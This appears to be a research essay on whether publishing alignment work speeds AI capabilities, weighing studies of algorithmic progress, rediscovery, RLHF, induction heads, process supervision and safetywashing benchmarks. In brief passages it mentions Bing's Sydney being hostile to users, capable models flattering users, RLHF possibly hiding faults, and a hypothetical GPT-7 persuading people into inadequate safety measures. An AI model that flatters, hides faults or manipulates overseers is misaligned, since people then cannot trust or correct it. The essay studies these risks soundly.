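jacob_cannell credited the smooth progress of deep learning to hardware and to small steps that depend on it. He thought the transformer was one of these steps because researchers already had similar designs, such as memory networks and neural Turing machines, which also let a network look things up in a store of information. If hardware decides when an idea becomes useful, many researchers will reach the idea at about the same time, because they get the new chips at about the same time. Withholding it then gains only a short delay.

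leogao also doubts that ideas alone matter much, but for a different reason. In leogao's view, the valuable thing is knowing which ideas are correct. Another commenter agreed and gave examples from the history of deep learning. Adam, a widely used method for adjusting a network during training, and batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside the network, both worked, but arguably not for the reasons people gave. A lot of brilliant work on Bayesian neural networks, which represent their own uncertainty, turned out to be basically useless. The commenter thought that newcomers overrate insight because they never hear about the clever failures, and because people often invent the explanation for a success afterwards.

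If that is right, the secret worth keeping is usually a test result, such as a graph that shows training time falling by half.

Older fields of computing give the smooth view some support. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) recounts a 2013 survey by Katja Grace, who compared progress in algorithms and hardware over several decades in areas such as chess, Go and physics simulation. Better algorithms contributed roughly half as much as better hardware in some areas and about the same amount in others. The improvements tended to be incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve over periods of years. Grace called her estimates optimistic, partly because people pay more attention to problems where progress is fast.

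### Missing pieces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated whether AI progress would be smooth in a series of discussions in 2021. Christiano expected slightly worse versions of any transformative AI to come first and already be valuable, because many people would be competing to build whatever was profitable. Yudkowsky thought the world was much worse at finding good ideas than Christiano assumed, and that a technology could go from nearly useless to very powerful once somebody supplied a missing piece.

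They therefore disagreed about how likely others are to rediscover an idea, as well as how large the steps are. If Christiano is right, large overlooked improvements are rare because somebody would already have profited from them, whereas on Yudkowsky's view, one researcher may have an idea that would change a great deal and that nobody else is close to finding.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes two schools of thought. One, which the author "vaguely" associates with Christiano, holds that people working on a machine-learning problem very quickly get close to the best efficiency their data and hardware allow. The other expects a huge collection of possible improvements that will take many thousands of person-years to find. The author mostly sides with the first school but makes an exception for paradigm shifts, in which researchers do something different rather than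 the same thing more efficiently. The author expects such a shift to lead suddenly to superintelligence, using very little computing power. Someone who believes this can ignore most capability ideas and still think a few are extremely dangerous to publish.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, now at his own company, Safe Superintelligence, gave ideas a large role in AI progress in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He called 2012 to 2020 an age of research and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, when companies knew that more data and computing power would give them a better model. He did not believe that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything, so he thought the field was returning to an "age of research," this time with big computers. He said so many companies had followed the same scaling recipe that there were now more companies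 than ideas. He later clarified that scaling would keep producing improvements but that something important would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

Sutskever also pointed out how little hardware some famous ideas had needed. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that helped start the deep-learning boom, was trained on two graphics processors. No experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, which he equated to about two modern ones. Patel objected that the transformer became the standard design only after people had tested it with more and more computing power, and Sutskever agreed. When Patel asked how models could learn as efficiently as people do, Sutskever said he had many opinions, but that this was one of the ideas people no longer discuss freely.

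He has a stake in this view being right. Safe Superintelligence had raised $3 billion, much less than some competitors, so it needs good ideas to matter more than size.

### How much of the gain came from a few changes

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated how quickly better methods were reducing the computing power needed to train a language model. They collected about 230 models from 2012 to 2023, along with scores for how well each model predicted standard texts. They started from a known formula for a model's prediction error:

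error = *E* + *A* / *N*^α + *B* / *D*^β

Here *N* is the number of adjustable values in the model, *D* is the amount of text it learns from, and the other letters are constants. Ho and colleagues assumed that better methods have the same effect as increasing *N* and *D* each by a fixed percentage every year, and chose the percentages that best fit the data. They found that the computing power needed for a given score halved about every eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over nine years, it fell by a factor of about 22,000.

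This progress looks smooth because the formula has a constant yearly rate, so it can't show whether a few ideas produced most of the gains. Ho and colleagues also fitted a version with a separate term for the transformer. In that version, switching to a transformer was equivalent to using 7.2 times as much computing power, or nearly two years of average progress, though the confidence interval runs from 3.3 to 45.7 times. They say experiments are a better way to measure single innovations. Their results do support the hardware part of jacob_cannell's claim, because they attribute 60% to 95% of the gain in performance to more computing power.

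Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran such experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They took a small modern transformer, undid one improvement at a time, and measured how much more computing power the model then needed to reach the same score. Most of the improvements cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of two. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced, cut it by a factor of about eight. Multiplying the separate savings would give a factor of almost 22, so the improvements partly overlap. This overlap makes secrecy less effective, because a developer who lacks one idea can get some of its benefit from another, even if nobody rediscovers the first.

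Gundlach and colleagues found a likely explanation for the gap between eight times and 22,000 times when they trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes. To reach a fairly poor score, the LSTM needed about eight times as much computing power as the transformer, but to reach a better score it needed 29 times as much. They extended this trend to 2023 training budgets and estimated a total saving of 3,360 times.

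| Change | Saving at 2023 budgets | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the transformer | 352 times | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| Everything else included | 2.6 times | 12% |

(The savings multiply, so the shares are shares of the logarithm. On this scale, a tenfold saving is half of a hundredfold one.)

Two changes therefore account for 88% of the estimated gain, but progress could still look smooth. The computing budgets of notable models grew about fourfold each year, and the transformer's advantage grew with them, so a single invention could produce steady gains for years. jacob_cannell may have been right that progress was smooth, even if he was wrong about the transformer. He could answer that the LSTM is the wrong comparison because the designs he mentioned already contained part of the transformer's idea. Gundlach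 and colleagues did not test those designs.

The 352 figure is also shaky. Anson Ho, first author of the 2024 study, points out in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate across about five orders of magnitude. They acknowledge that researchers have spent years learning to train transformers well, and that similar effort might have made LSTMs look better. Their total is also below the 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data or many small innovations they did not measure could explain the gap.

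If advantages do grow with scale, an author may not be able to tell how important her own idea is. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the transformer gave the same benefit as using about 77 times as much computing power at 2017 budgets, when it was new, and far less in very small models. They add that some ideas might make small models worse and large ones better. An alignment researcher who notices that a change makes a small network train slightly faster therefore may not know whether the spillover is trivial or very large. Her readers can't tell either, unless they have the computing power to try the change on a large model.

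Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has described a similar mixture of small and large ideas. In a 2025 passage quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he says that every leading company regularly finds ways to get the same result with less computing power. Many of these cut the computing power needed by a factor of about 1.2, some by 2, and a few by 10, so it takes 12 or 13 of the small ones to match one of the largest. The post disputes Amodei's guess that these savings amount to about fourfold a year, and suggests that he may be counting some hardware improvements twice. It says that, apart from the transformer itself, better learning algorithms have probably saved less than a factor of ten since 2018.

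### Better data

Some of the progress that researchers attribute to algorithms may come from training data instead. Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, compares Llama 2, which learned mostly from random web pages, with the newer Qwen3. Qwen3's developers trained it on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions to improve its test scores. Millidge suspects that Llama 2 is still better at recalling obscure forum posts from 2008, an ability that nobody measures.

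Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tried to separate the effects of better training text from those of better recipes for building models. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one published recipe and one public collection of text, and trained small models using combinations of them. Between the first and last year, better text reduced the computing power needed for a given score on a set of fairly easy tests by a factor of 12, and better recipes reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The two improvements were mostly independent, so a developer could benefit from one without the other.

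Patel and Han caution against concluding that recipes hardly matter. Much of the research on models has made it possible to train very large ones, by keeping training from breaking down or running out of memory, and experiments with small models can't show that benefit. Careful selection of text may also matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text too.

Still, if data accounts for much of the progress, less of that progress depends on single ideas. Developers improve their data through a lot of filtering, testing and buying, and nobody can accidentally give away all that work in a forum post. A clever rule for choosing text could leak, but a competitor would still have to collect the text.

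The answer also depends on when the comparison starts. The cost of training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 in 2019 to $73 seven years later, a factor of about 600. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* offers a guess at the breakdown, with a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from adjustments to particular hardware and 8 from better data. No single contribution dominates, but GPT-2 was already a transformer, so this comparison leaves out the transformer's invention. In a comparison that starts in 2012, that invention outweighs most of the other improvements.

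Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, may have been another, more recent large step. According to an August 2025 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, they were as big an improvement as the transformer on at least some benchmarks. The studies by Ho and by Gundlach and their colleagues leave such models out.

Nobody knows the overall rate of progress precisely. In his Epoch AI newsletter of February 2026, Anson Ho guessed that better algorithms and data together reduce the computing power needed for a given capability about tenfold each year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He mentions Parker Whitfill's criticism that Ho's own 2024 estimate may have been up to nine times too high. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher figure, but for a different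 quantity, which is how fast the resources needed to match what somebody else has already achieved fall.

A high rate of progress is compatible with either view, because a tenfold yearly gain could come from one idea or from a thousand. None of these studies measures how long it would have taken someone else to find the same ideas. Even if the transformer accounts for 72% of the gain, someone else might have invented it six months later or ten years later.

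### Who else would have found it

The computing power needed to develop an idea gives a rough indication of how many people could have found it. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) listed 36 innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, and added up the computing power used in the published experiments for each. About half would still have been possible if developers had been limited to the computing power OpenAI used to train GPT-2, or to eight H100s, which are high-end AI chips. Many university groups could have worked within those limits, which suggests that several people could have made each of these discoveries.

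Barnett found that the computing power used to develop new innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations whose experiments needed almost no computation. If the trends continue, the typical innovation of 2028 will need about a thousand H100s. Fewer organisations will then be able to find or check such an idea, so a withheld one might stay hidden for longer. Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, secret work at closed companies, and many of the later tests that showed an idea still worked in large models. By leogao's reasoning, those later tests provided much of the value.

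One corrected mistake shows an actual lag, which is rarely visible. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI published mistaken advice on how large a model should be for a given amount of text. Everybody could have gained by correcting it, but a group at DeepMind published better advice only in 2022. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that this correction, the second row of the table, was worth a factor of 3.7 by 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests two reasons for the delay. The mistake made little difference until models became huge, and noticing it took a series of very expensive training runs. Two years is therefore a plausible lag even for an important idea in a crowded field, although some company may have found the mistake earlier and kept quiet.

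In 1922, William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz) and natural selection (Darwin and Wallace). The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1961 that multiple discovery is the norm in science. More recently, Michaël Bikard has looked for "idea twins" by finding pairs of papers that scientists regularly cite side by side for the same result.

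These studies show that rediscovery is common, but they don't measure what share of all ideas would have had a second discoverer. Ogburn and Thomas collected only ideas with more than one discoverer, and Bikard's method finds only those. People may also call two discoveries the same when they differ in important details, or simultaneous when they were years apart. Both mistakes make ideas look more replaceable than they are.

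Publication has the opposite effect, as Merton recognised, because scientists who read that their problem has been solved usually stop working on it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a second person would find each idea an average of two years after the first, and is equally likely to do so at any moment. If the first person publishes at once and everybody hears about it within three months, only about 12% of ideas will have a visible second discoverer, and the other 88% will look as if nobody else was close.

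Sudden jumps in a technology don't settle the matter either. AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped found, searched the history of technology and found ten clear cases in which some measure moved more than a century ahead of its previous trend, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. As Yudkowsky would expect, these cases show that progress isn't always smooth, but they don't show how often jumps happen, because the group mostly looked where somebody already suspected one.

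But some of the ten jumps had little to do with a new idea. The steamship *Great Eastern* and the George Washington Bridge made the list mainly because their builders decided to build far larger than before. Nuclear weapons did depend on a discovery, and they made explosives enormously more powerful in one step. Yet Rotblat correctly assumed that scientists elsewhere were doing experiments similar to his, so even an idea with very large effects can be one that others are about to have.

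### When AI systems look for ideas

Patel and Han report a comment by Ryan Greenblatt that many past improvements in training data look like ones automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and seeing which did best. If this kind of progress speeds up, withholding a method for selecting text will gain very little time.

It is less clear how much of the search AI systems already do. Epoch AI reported in July 2026 that contributions to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, showed signs of help from AI. The share of working days on which contributors added code that would normally take very high effort rose from about 2% in the second quarter of 2025 to about 8% a year later. But this measures programming, and a contributor who finishes four times as many large changes may be carrying out plans that people made. A growing team or a new deadline could also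 raise the figure.

Faster search might also produce less than expected. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues from the experiments with LSTMs and transformers that much of the past improvement in algorithms helped mainly at large scales. It therefore rejects economists' usual assumption that an AI system's capabilities are the product of its algorithms and its training compute, so that doubling the quality of the algorithms doubles the capabilities. In the extreme case it models, better algorithms help only if there is enough computing power to use them. In that case, if automated researchers suddenly produced much better algorithms, their company would have to wait for more chips to get the full benefit. Publishing one of those algorithms early would do less immediate harm, but the idea would be ready for use when the chips arrived.

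For alignment researchers, the largest change may be that untested ideas get tested. Chan and leogao expect capabilities researchers to ignore such ideas, but an automated researcher could read every alignment paper, pick out each remark about how to train a network, and run a small experiment on it. Remarks that were once harmless might then contribute to capabilities.

An alignment paper could lead a company to test an idea years sooner, even if the company's AI systems would have thought of the idea without reading the paper. Suppose those systems have a list of 100,000 plausible changes to the company's training method, and the company can test 1,000 a month. If it picks them at random, a given idea will wait about 50 months on average. A paper that gives a good reason to expect one of them to work could move it to the front of the list, which makes the paper an attention hazard in Bostrom's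 sense. Better automated judgement or more chips would shorten the wait.

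## How far alignment research has advanced capabilities

Chan asked Leake for examples of alignment research that had turned out to help capabilities. The usual candidates are RLHF, research into how transformers work internally, and process supervision, which trains a model on the individual steps of its reasoning. Developers or other researchers plainly used all three, but it is much less clear how long they would have gone without them if alignment researchers had not done the work.

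### RLHF

People can often tell which of two answers is better even if they couldn't write a rule for scoring answers, and RLHF makes use of this. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which clip came closer to the goal. They trained a second network, the reward model, to give each clip a score *r* that fitted these choices. The method assumes that a person prefers clip A to clip B with probability

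*P*(A over B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

so a clip that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The robot then practised by trial and error to earn high scores. After about 900 comparisons it could do a backflip, for which nobody had written a scoring rule.

OpenAI later applied the method to language models. For InstructGPT (2022), its researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate good answers that people had written. They then had people rank the model's answers, trained a reward model on the rankings, and trained the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Evaluators preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model was better at doing what people asked, though it didn't know more. That improvement is both an alignment result and something customers pay for.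 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, in November 2022.

Christiano (2023), in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, defended his work on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). He had wanted to work on harder methods that need the same ingredients, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Before 2017, most machine-learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human judgements, so they took no interest in what would go wrong if somebody did. He thought a working version would get them interested in those problems.

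He argued that the harm was limited because imitating good answers works nearly as well as RLHF, and because the more RLHF mattered commercially, the more certain it was that someone would develop it. His "wild" guess was that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 had sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and shortened timelines by perhaps a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three years is about three days.

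One commenter thought this was far too low. The commenter believed that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, and that ChatGPT set off a race between Google and Microsoft and had the effect of roughly $10 billion of extra investment in capabilities. The commenter also doubted that others were about to do the same, saying that Anthropic was the only other capabilities company to have built its own RLHF process before ChatGPT came out, and that many of the same people had founded it.

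Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and that OpenAI had for the first time put it in a chat window anyone could easily use. The public hadn't noticed how good language models had become and would soon have found out anyway. He expected that a chatbot trained only to imitate good conversations would have caused nearly the same excitement.

Christiano and the commenter then tried to agree on how much sooner powerful AI would arrive because of ChatGPT's release. The commenter put total investment in AI at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, so another $10 billion would be an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano thought such an increase might bring powerful AI forward by one or two weeks, and guessed that the release's whole effect was one to four weeks. The commenter guessed eight to sixteen weeks, because more of the new money would go directly into building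 AGI and there was some chance that the race had become much worse. The commenter credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would be at least four to eight weeks.

Soon afterwards, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became notorious for its hostility to users. The commenter, an outsider, guessed that Microsoft had trained it by imitation without RLHF, and took the result as evidence that imitation doesn't produce a sellable product. Another participant thought Microsoft had simply done the imitation badly, since Sydney repeated itself far more than older models also trained without RLHF. Nobody could settle the question without knowing how Microsoft had trained Sydney.

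Even the higher estimate is weak evidence for secrecy, because OpenAI's own staff had helped invent RLHF and went on developing it. If they had kept every result inside the company, OpenAI could still have released ChatGPT, although competitors might have taken longer to copy it. The RLHF case is therefore more relevant to which research to do, and where to do it, than to whether to publish it.

If others would soon have developed RLHF, developing it early also helped alignment only briefly. The commenter recalled that people who played down the harm by saying this had also said the work might not happen without them. Christiano avoided this contradiction by claiming only that companies would have developed RLHF later, when they needed it for their products, and that alignment researchers would have had it for several years by then. But he conceded that most of the follow-up methods he had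 hoped for didn't work well on models the size of GPT-3. He thought the best argument against the value of the early work was that researchers could have done other work until somebody else developed RLHF. RLHF didn't have to help alignment much to be worth it if the delay at stake was a few days, but if it was four to eight weeks, the early work had to save alignment researchers at least that long.

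### Induction heads

If a text mentions "Professor Okafor" and later contains the word "Professor" again, a language model will probably predict "Okafor" next. Researchers at Anthropic found the mechanism behind this in 2021 and named it an induction head. One part of the network labels each word with the word before it, so "Okafor" carries the label "Professor." A later part finds an earlier word whose label matches the current word and copies that earlier word as its prediction. In 2022 the researchers argued that induction heads explain much of a model's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

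The finding soon helped researchers who were trying to replace the transformer. A transformer's attention compares every word with every other, so a text twice as long takes about four times as much computation. State-space models avoid this by carrying forward a running summary of the text, but they were worse at language. In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues looked for the reason with small artificial tests. One test required the model to do what an induction head does, and another required it to recall which item had appeared with a given key. On the first, attention scored 100% and an existing state-space model scored about 36%. The team then designed a new layer, H3, that could pass both tests. A small model that combined H3 layers with two attention layers predicted text slightly better than a transformer of the same size. Hyena (2023), which was designed using similar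 tests, matched a transformer's quality with 20% less training computation on texts of about 2,000 words and word fragments.

This is a real case of spillover through publication. The people who designed H3 and Hyena didn't work at Anthropic, and Payor named Hyena as the sort of thing that published work on transformers inspires. But a 20% saving is a factor of 1.25, about the size of the small improvements that Amodei says every leading company regularly finds. The designers also took only a test from interpretability, not a design, and they could have used an older test, since the inventors of the neural Turing machine had tested it on recalling paired items in 2014. Anyone comparing state-space models with transformers would probably have soon noticed that the state-space models were bad at looking things up.

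Hyena never displaced the transformer, but the discovery of induction heads also influenced later work. The paper introducing Mamba, a later state-space model, used a test based on induction heads too, and some companies now sell models that mix Mamba layers with attention. The discovery probably had a small effect on those products, since many other ideas went into them, but it is hard to say when a basic discovery stops influencing later work.

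For their 2023 proposal on graded release, Hobbhahn and Chan looked for alignment research that had advanced capabilities. They concluded that research interpreting particular networks had led to very few capability gains that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and cited two exceptions. In the discussion that followed, one commenter suspected a less visible effect. Machine-learning courses use the explanations of Chris Olah, who leads Anthropic's interpretability research, so widely that the commenter said somebody who wanted to build AGI as fast as possible would do well to hire him. If those explanations make thousands of students slightly better engineers, citations won't show it. Another commenter thought teachers chose the explanations because they were interesting and well presented, and offered even odds that none would be among the ten readings good engineers recommended most for getting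 better at their work. The first commenter wanted 2:1 odds in their favour to take the other side.

Since then, researchers have begun to use interpretability during training. In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to traits such as flattery. Adding one of these patterns while training the model on bad data made it less likely to acquire the trait, with little loss on a test of general knowledge. Goodfire's detector for made-up answers also improves how a model behaves. Neither method makes it cheaper to train a more capable model, though both could make a better product.

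### Process supervision

A model can reach the right answer to a math problem through two mistakes that cancel out. Developers who reward only the final answer (outcome supervision) also reward those mistakes. With process supervision, they reward each correct step. Many alignment researchers prefer process supervision because it trains the model to reason in ways people have approved, rather than in any way that gets results.

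In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI compared reward models trained on feedback about final answers with reward models trained on feedback about each step of a solution. For the second method, they collected about 800,000 human judgements of individual steps and used them to train a reward model. A language model then wrote 1,860 solutions to each problem in a set of competition mathematics problems, and the reward model picked one.

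| How the final answer was chosen | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The most common answer | 69.6% |
| A reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
| A reward model trained on individual steps | 78.2% |

Alignment researchers call the performance a developer gives up for safety an "alignment tax." Lightman and colleagues said the tax was negative in this case because the safer method also worked better. A company will adopt such a method without being asked. But the alignment benefit and the capability spillover come from the same experiment, so nobody could have published one without the other.

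OpenAI's publication of its work on process supervision, which rewards a model for individual reasoning steps, probably didn't save capabilities researchers much time. Researchers at DeepMind had published a similar comparison with rewarding final answers in 2022, on easier problems, so at least two companies were already working on the idea. Some developers of reasoning models also didn't adopt it. DeepSeek, the Chinese company that released R1 in January 2025, reported that it had tried rewarding individual steps, run into difficulties, and relied mainly on checking final answers. OpenAI has not explained in detail how it trained its own reasoning models, so process supervision may have contributed more there. OpenAI also released 800,000 judgements of individual steps, which may have been more useful to other developers than the idea, since collecting them took far more work.

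Scalable oversight, the research programme behind this work, was supposed to let people supervise AI systems whose actions they don't fully understand. According to *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), people increasingly used the term for step-by-step feedback and better mathematics scores.

### What safety tests measure

To find out how often this happens, Ren and colleagues looked for safety tests on which a company could do better just by building a more capable model. They define "safetywashing" as presenting work as safety research when it doesn't especially improve safety.

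They took 26 chat models and collected their scores on 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They rescaled each test so that its scores had the same average and spread. Then they used principal component analysis to find the set of weights that best captured the differences between models. A model's capability score is the weighted sum

*C* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*₁₂*z*₁₂

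where *z* is its rescaled result on a test and *w* the weight of that test. This one number accounted for about 71% of the variation. Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety test, and measured how well the rankings agreed. Identical rankings give a correlation of 100%, unrelated ones give about zero, and exactly opposite ones give −100%.

| What the safety test measures | Test | Correlation with capability |
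|---|---|---|
| Understanding of long passages, used in scalable oversight | QuALITY | 88.8% |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Knowing how likely its answers are to be right | RMS calibration error | 20.1% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
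| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

The tests of general ability had an average correlation of 67.5% with each other. Ren and colleagues estimate that around half the safety tests they studied followed general ability at least as closely as an ordinary capability test does. More capable models tended to do worse on some other safety tests, because they flattered users more and knew more that could help somebody build a weapon.

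Small differences in how researchers score a test can change the result. A calibrated model is right 80% of the time when it claims to be 80% sure. A model that always claims 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, and so is one that always claims 90% and is right 90% of the time. The Brier score, a common measure on which lower is better, also penalises uncertainty, so it gives the first model 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and the second 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. On a general-knowledge test, Ren and colleagues found a correlation of 95.5% between the Brier score and accuracy, compared with 20.1% for the measure in the table.

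The table doesn't identify which research topics are dangerous, because its correlations compare finished models, and most of the differences between those models come from size, data and computing power. More capable models tend to do better on TruthfulQA, but that doesn't show that publishing a method for avoiding misconceptions would make other models more capable. A low correlation doesn't guarantee that a topic is safe either. If a team working on jailbreaks found a cheaper way to train large models, developers would use it for everything, even though resistance to jailbreaks has little to do with capability. The study also leaves out interpretability, for lack of established tests, so it provides no evidence about induction heads.

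The results matter more for estimating the benefit to alignment. If larger models will avoid common misconceptions anyway, teaching today's models to avoid them saves alignment researchers little time, and even a slight boost to capabilities could outweigh that benefit. Ren and colleagues advise safety researchers to leave problems that scale will solve and work on those that will persist or get worse. They also report that plausible arguments were a poor guide to which tests would track capability. People justify two kinds of research on resisting attacks in much the same words, but tests based on tricky or altered sentences had correlations with capability of 46% to 82%, while those based on jailbreaks had negative correlations. This is a reason to doubt verbal arguments that a piece of work helps only safety.

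They conclude more broadly that alignment theory is counterproductive as a guide to machine-learning research, which goes beyond their evidence. The theory's failure to predict how current tests correlate doesn't show that it is wrong about future systems, for which nobody has a test.

Later studies of AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions, found no single pattern.

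- *PropensityBench* (2025) reports only a weak relation between a model's general ability and its tendency towards dangerous behaviour.
- *LPS-Bench* (2026) finds that more capable models are generally safer when they operate a computer over long tasks, though its safety score leaves out runs in which the model failed to carry out the task.
- *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites several tests on which more capable models were easier to attack or misbehaved more on their own, but its authors did not check those results themselves.

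Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of models. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) describes two agent-safety tests whose scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models but +0.02 across 18. On one of those tests, a program that answered "unsafe" to every question would have beaten five of the 21 models that produced valid results. After adjusting three safety scores for general knowledge, the study found no detectable link between them and success at ordinary agent tasks. So the close relation between safety and capability that Ren and colleagues found for question-answering tests in 2024 doesn't automatically extend to agents.

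### Investment and risk-taking

The dispute over ChatGPT was mostly about the effect that worries Nielsen, in which alignment work makes AI easier to sell and so attracts investment.

Christiano accepts that this happens but thinks it is unwise to slow AI down by keeping it bad at doing what people want. He compares this to opposing improvements to the tax system so that taxes stay painful and the public resists new ones. He also expects much of the delay to disappear later, because people would underestimate AI for longer and then invest very quickly once they realised their mistake. He would rather see the first transformative systems come from $10 billion training runs than from $1 billion ones, since the cheaper runs would leave more room for a sudden increase. If three quarters of the delay disappeared, the commenter's four to eight weeks would shrink to one or two.

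Safety research can also lead developers to take more risks, as better brakes may lead some drivers to go faster. Robert Trager, Paolo Bova, Nicholas Emery-Xu, Eoghan Stafford and Allan Dafoe studied this in a model where competing developers trade safety against performance. A simpler example, with one developer and invented numbers, shows how better safety can even raise the risk.

Say a company's business is worth 1, and making its AI more powerful by an amount *x* adds *x* to that value. The extra power also creates a probability *kx* of a disaster that would destroy the business. The company chooses *x* to maximise its expected value,

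(1 + *x*)(1 − *kx*)

which gives *x* = (1 − *k*) / 2*k*. If *k* is 0.8, the company chooses *x* = 0.125 and accepts a 10% risk of disaster. Now safety researchers halve the danger of each unit of power, so *k* falls to 0.4. The company chooses *x* = 0.75, and the risk rises to 30%. The company is better off, because its expected value has grown from about 1.01 to 1.23. Everybody else faces three times the risk, and the company has no reason to count their losses.

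The result changes if something other than fear of disaster limits the company. If it can't yet build anything beyond *x* = 0.2, better safety reduces the risk from 10% to 8%. This case may be more realistic while developers are already building the most powerful systems they can afford. A developer that ignores the danger completely also won't take more risk when given a safer method, because fear of disaster wasn't limiting it.

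Secrecy is a poor remedy for this problem. A developer that keeps a safety method to itself can still take just as many risks because of it, and competition gives it a reason to. Publishing the method would tempt more developers to take such risks, but it would also give them the method's protection.

Some people worry that alignment methods encourage unwarranted confidence. RLHF trains a model to produce answers that look good to people, so it could hide a fault without removing it. Christiano replied that researchers who want to study such faults can still train models without RLHF, or with a supervisor that is easy to fool. He also thought that companies without RLHF would find other superficial fixes before they looked for a deep one. These are good answers to the charge that RLHF prevents better research, but weaker answers to the worry that a company will see a well-behaved model and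 decide that alignment is going fine.

### Demski's case for advancing both

Most authors who defend publication treat spillover as a harm that the benefits outweigh. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), the alignment theorist Abram Demski suggests that for some work the capability gain is part of the benefit. He is worried about "slop," output that looks convincing but is wrong. When he asked the models of early 2025 for mathematical proofs, they often gave arguments that seemed sound until he found a step that assumed the conclusion.

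He builds on an essay by John Wentworth and fears that a company will one day ask such a system how to align a superintelligence, receive a persuasive plan that doesn't work, and carry it out. To prevent this, he wants AI that applies what it knows wherever it is relevant, recognises the limits of its knowledge, and corrects its mistakes instead of defending them. He thinks logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before anyone has proved them, may help. He admits that some of his colleagues have long thought the theory too dangerous to bring to mainstream AI developers because they fear it would speed up capabilities.

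Demski illustrates the choice with two stories about an imaginary method that makes language models reason consistently. In one, its inventor keeps it secret. Two years later, a future model called GPT-7 persuades everybody to adopt inadequate safety measures, and by then it is too late for the secret method to attract attention. In the other, the inventor publishes it. AI advances faster, but GPT-7 judges its own safety proposals realistically. Demski concedes that no single insight is likely to be so powerful.

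One commenter answered that AI that produces slop is AI that doesn't work very well. In this commenter's view, the main obstacle to superintelligence is AI's inability to form correct and coherent ideas about complicated subjects, and Demski proposes to remove that obstacle. If the work brings useful research assistants and dangerous AI each one day closer, the commenter argued, alignment researchers gain no time to use the assistants, and the effect is the same as if they had stopped working for a day. A more sympathetic commenter thought Demski had in mind something like three days of progress on useful assistants for each day of progress on dangerous AI, but the first commenter saw no reason to expect that ratio.

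Demski rejected the single scale of progress and described what AI can do as a landscape with cliffs. A system may do very well on every task that people can easily check and fail badly on tasks just beyond those, so its users don't notice when they have moved past what it can do. Better reasoning would let AI do more, but it would also turn the cliffs into slopes, giving people some warning before a system fails badly.

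The objector replied that developers will have to solve this problem on the way to superintelligence anyway, so the world will get the benefit without help from alignment researchers. Publishing the solution now would help only if some other obstacle then delayed superintelligence, and the objector couldn't think of a plausible one. This seems to me the strongest point against Demski, because it applies the test of rediscovery to the benefit as well as the harm. If both would arrive together anyway, publishing early mostly leaves less time before superintelligence.

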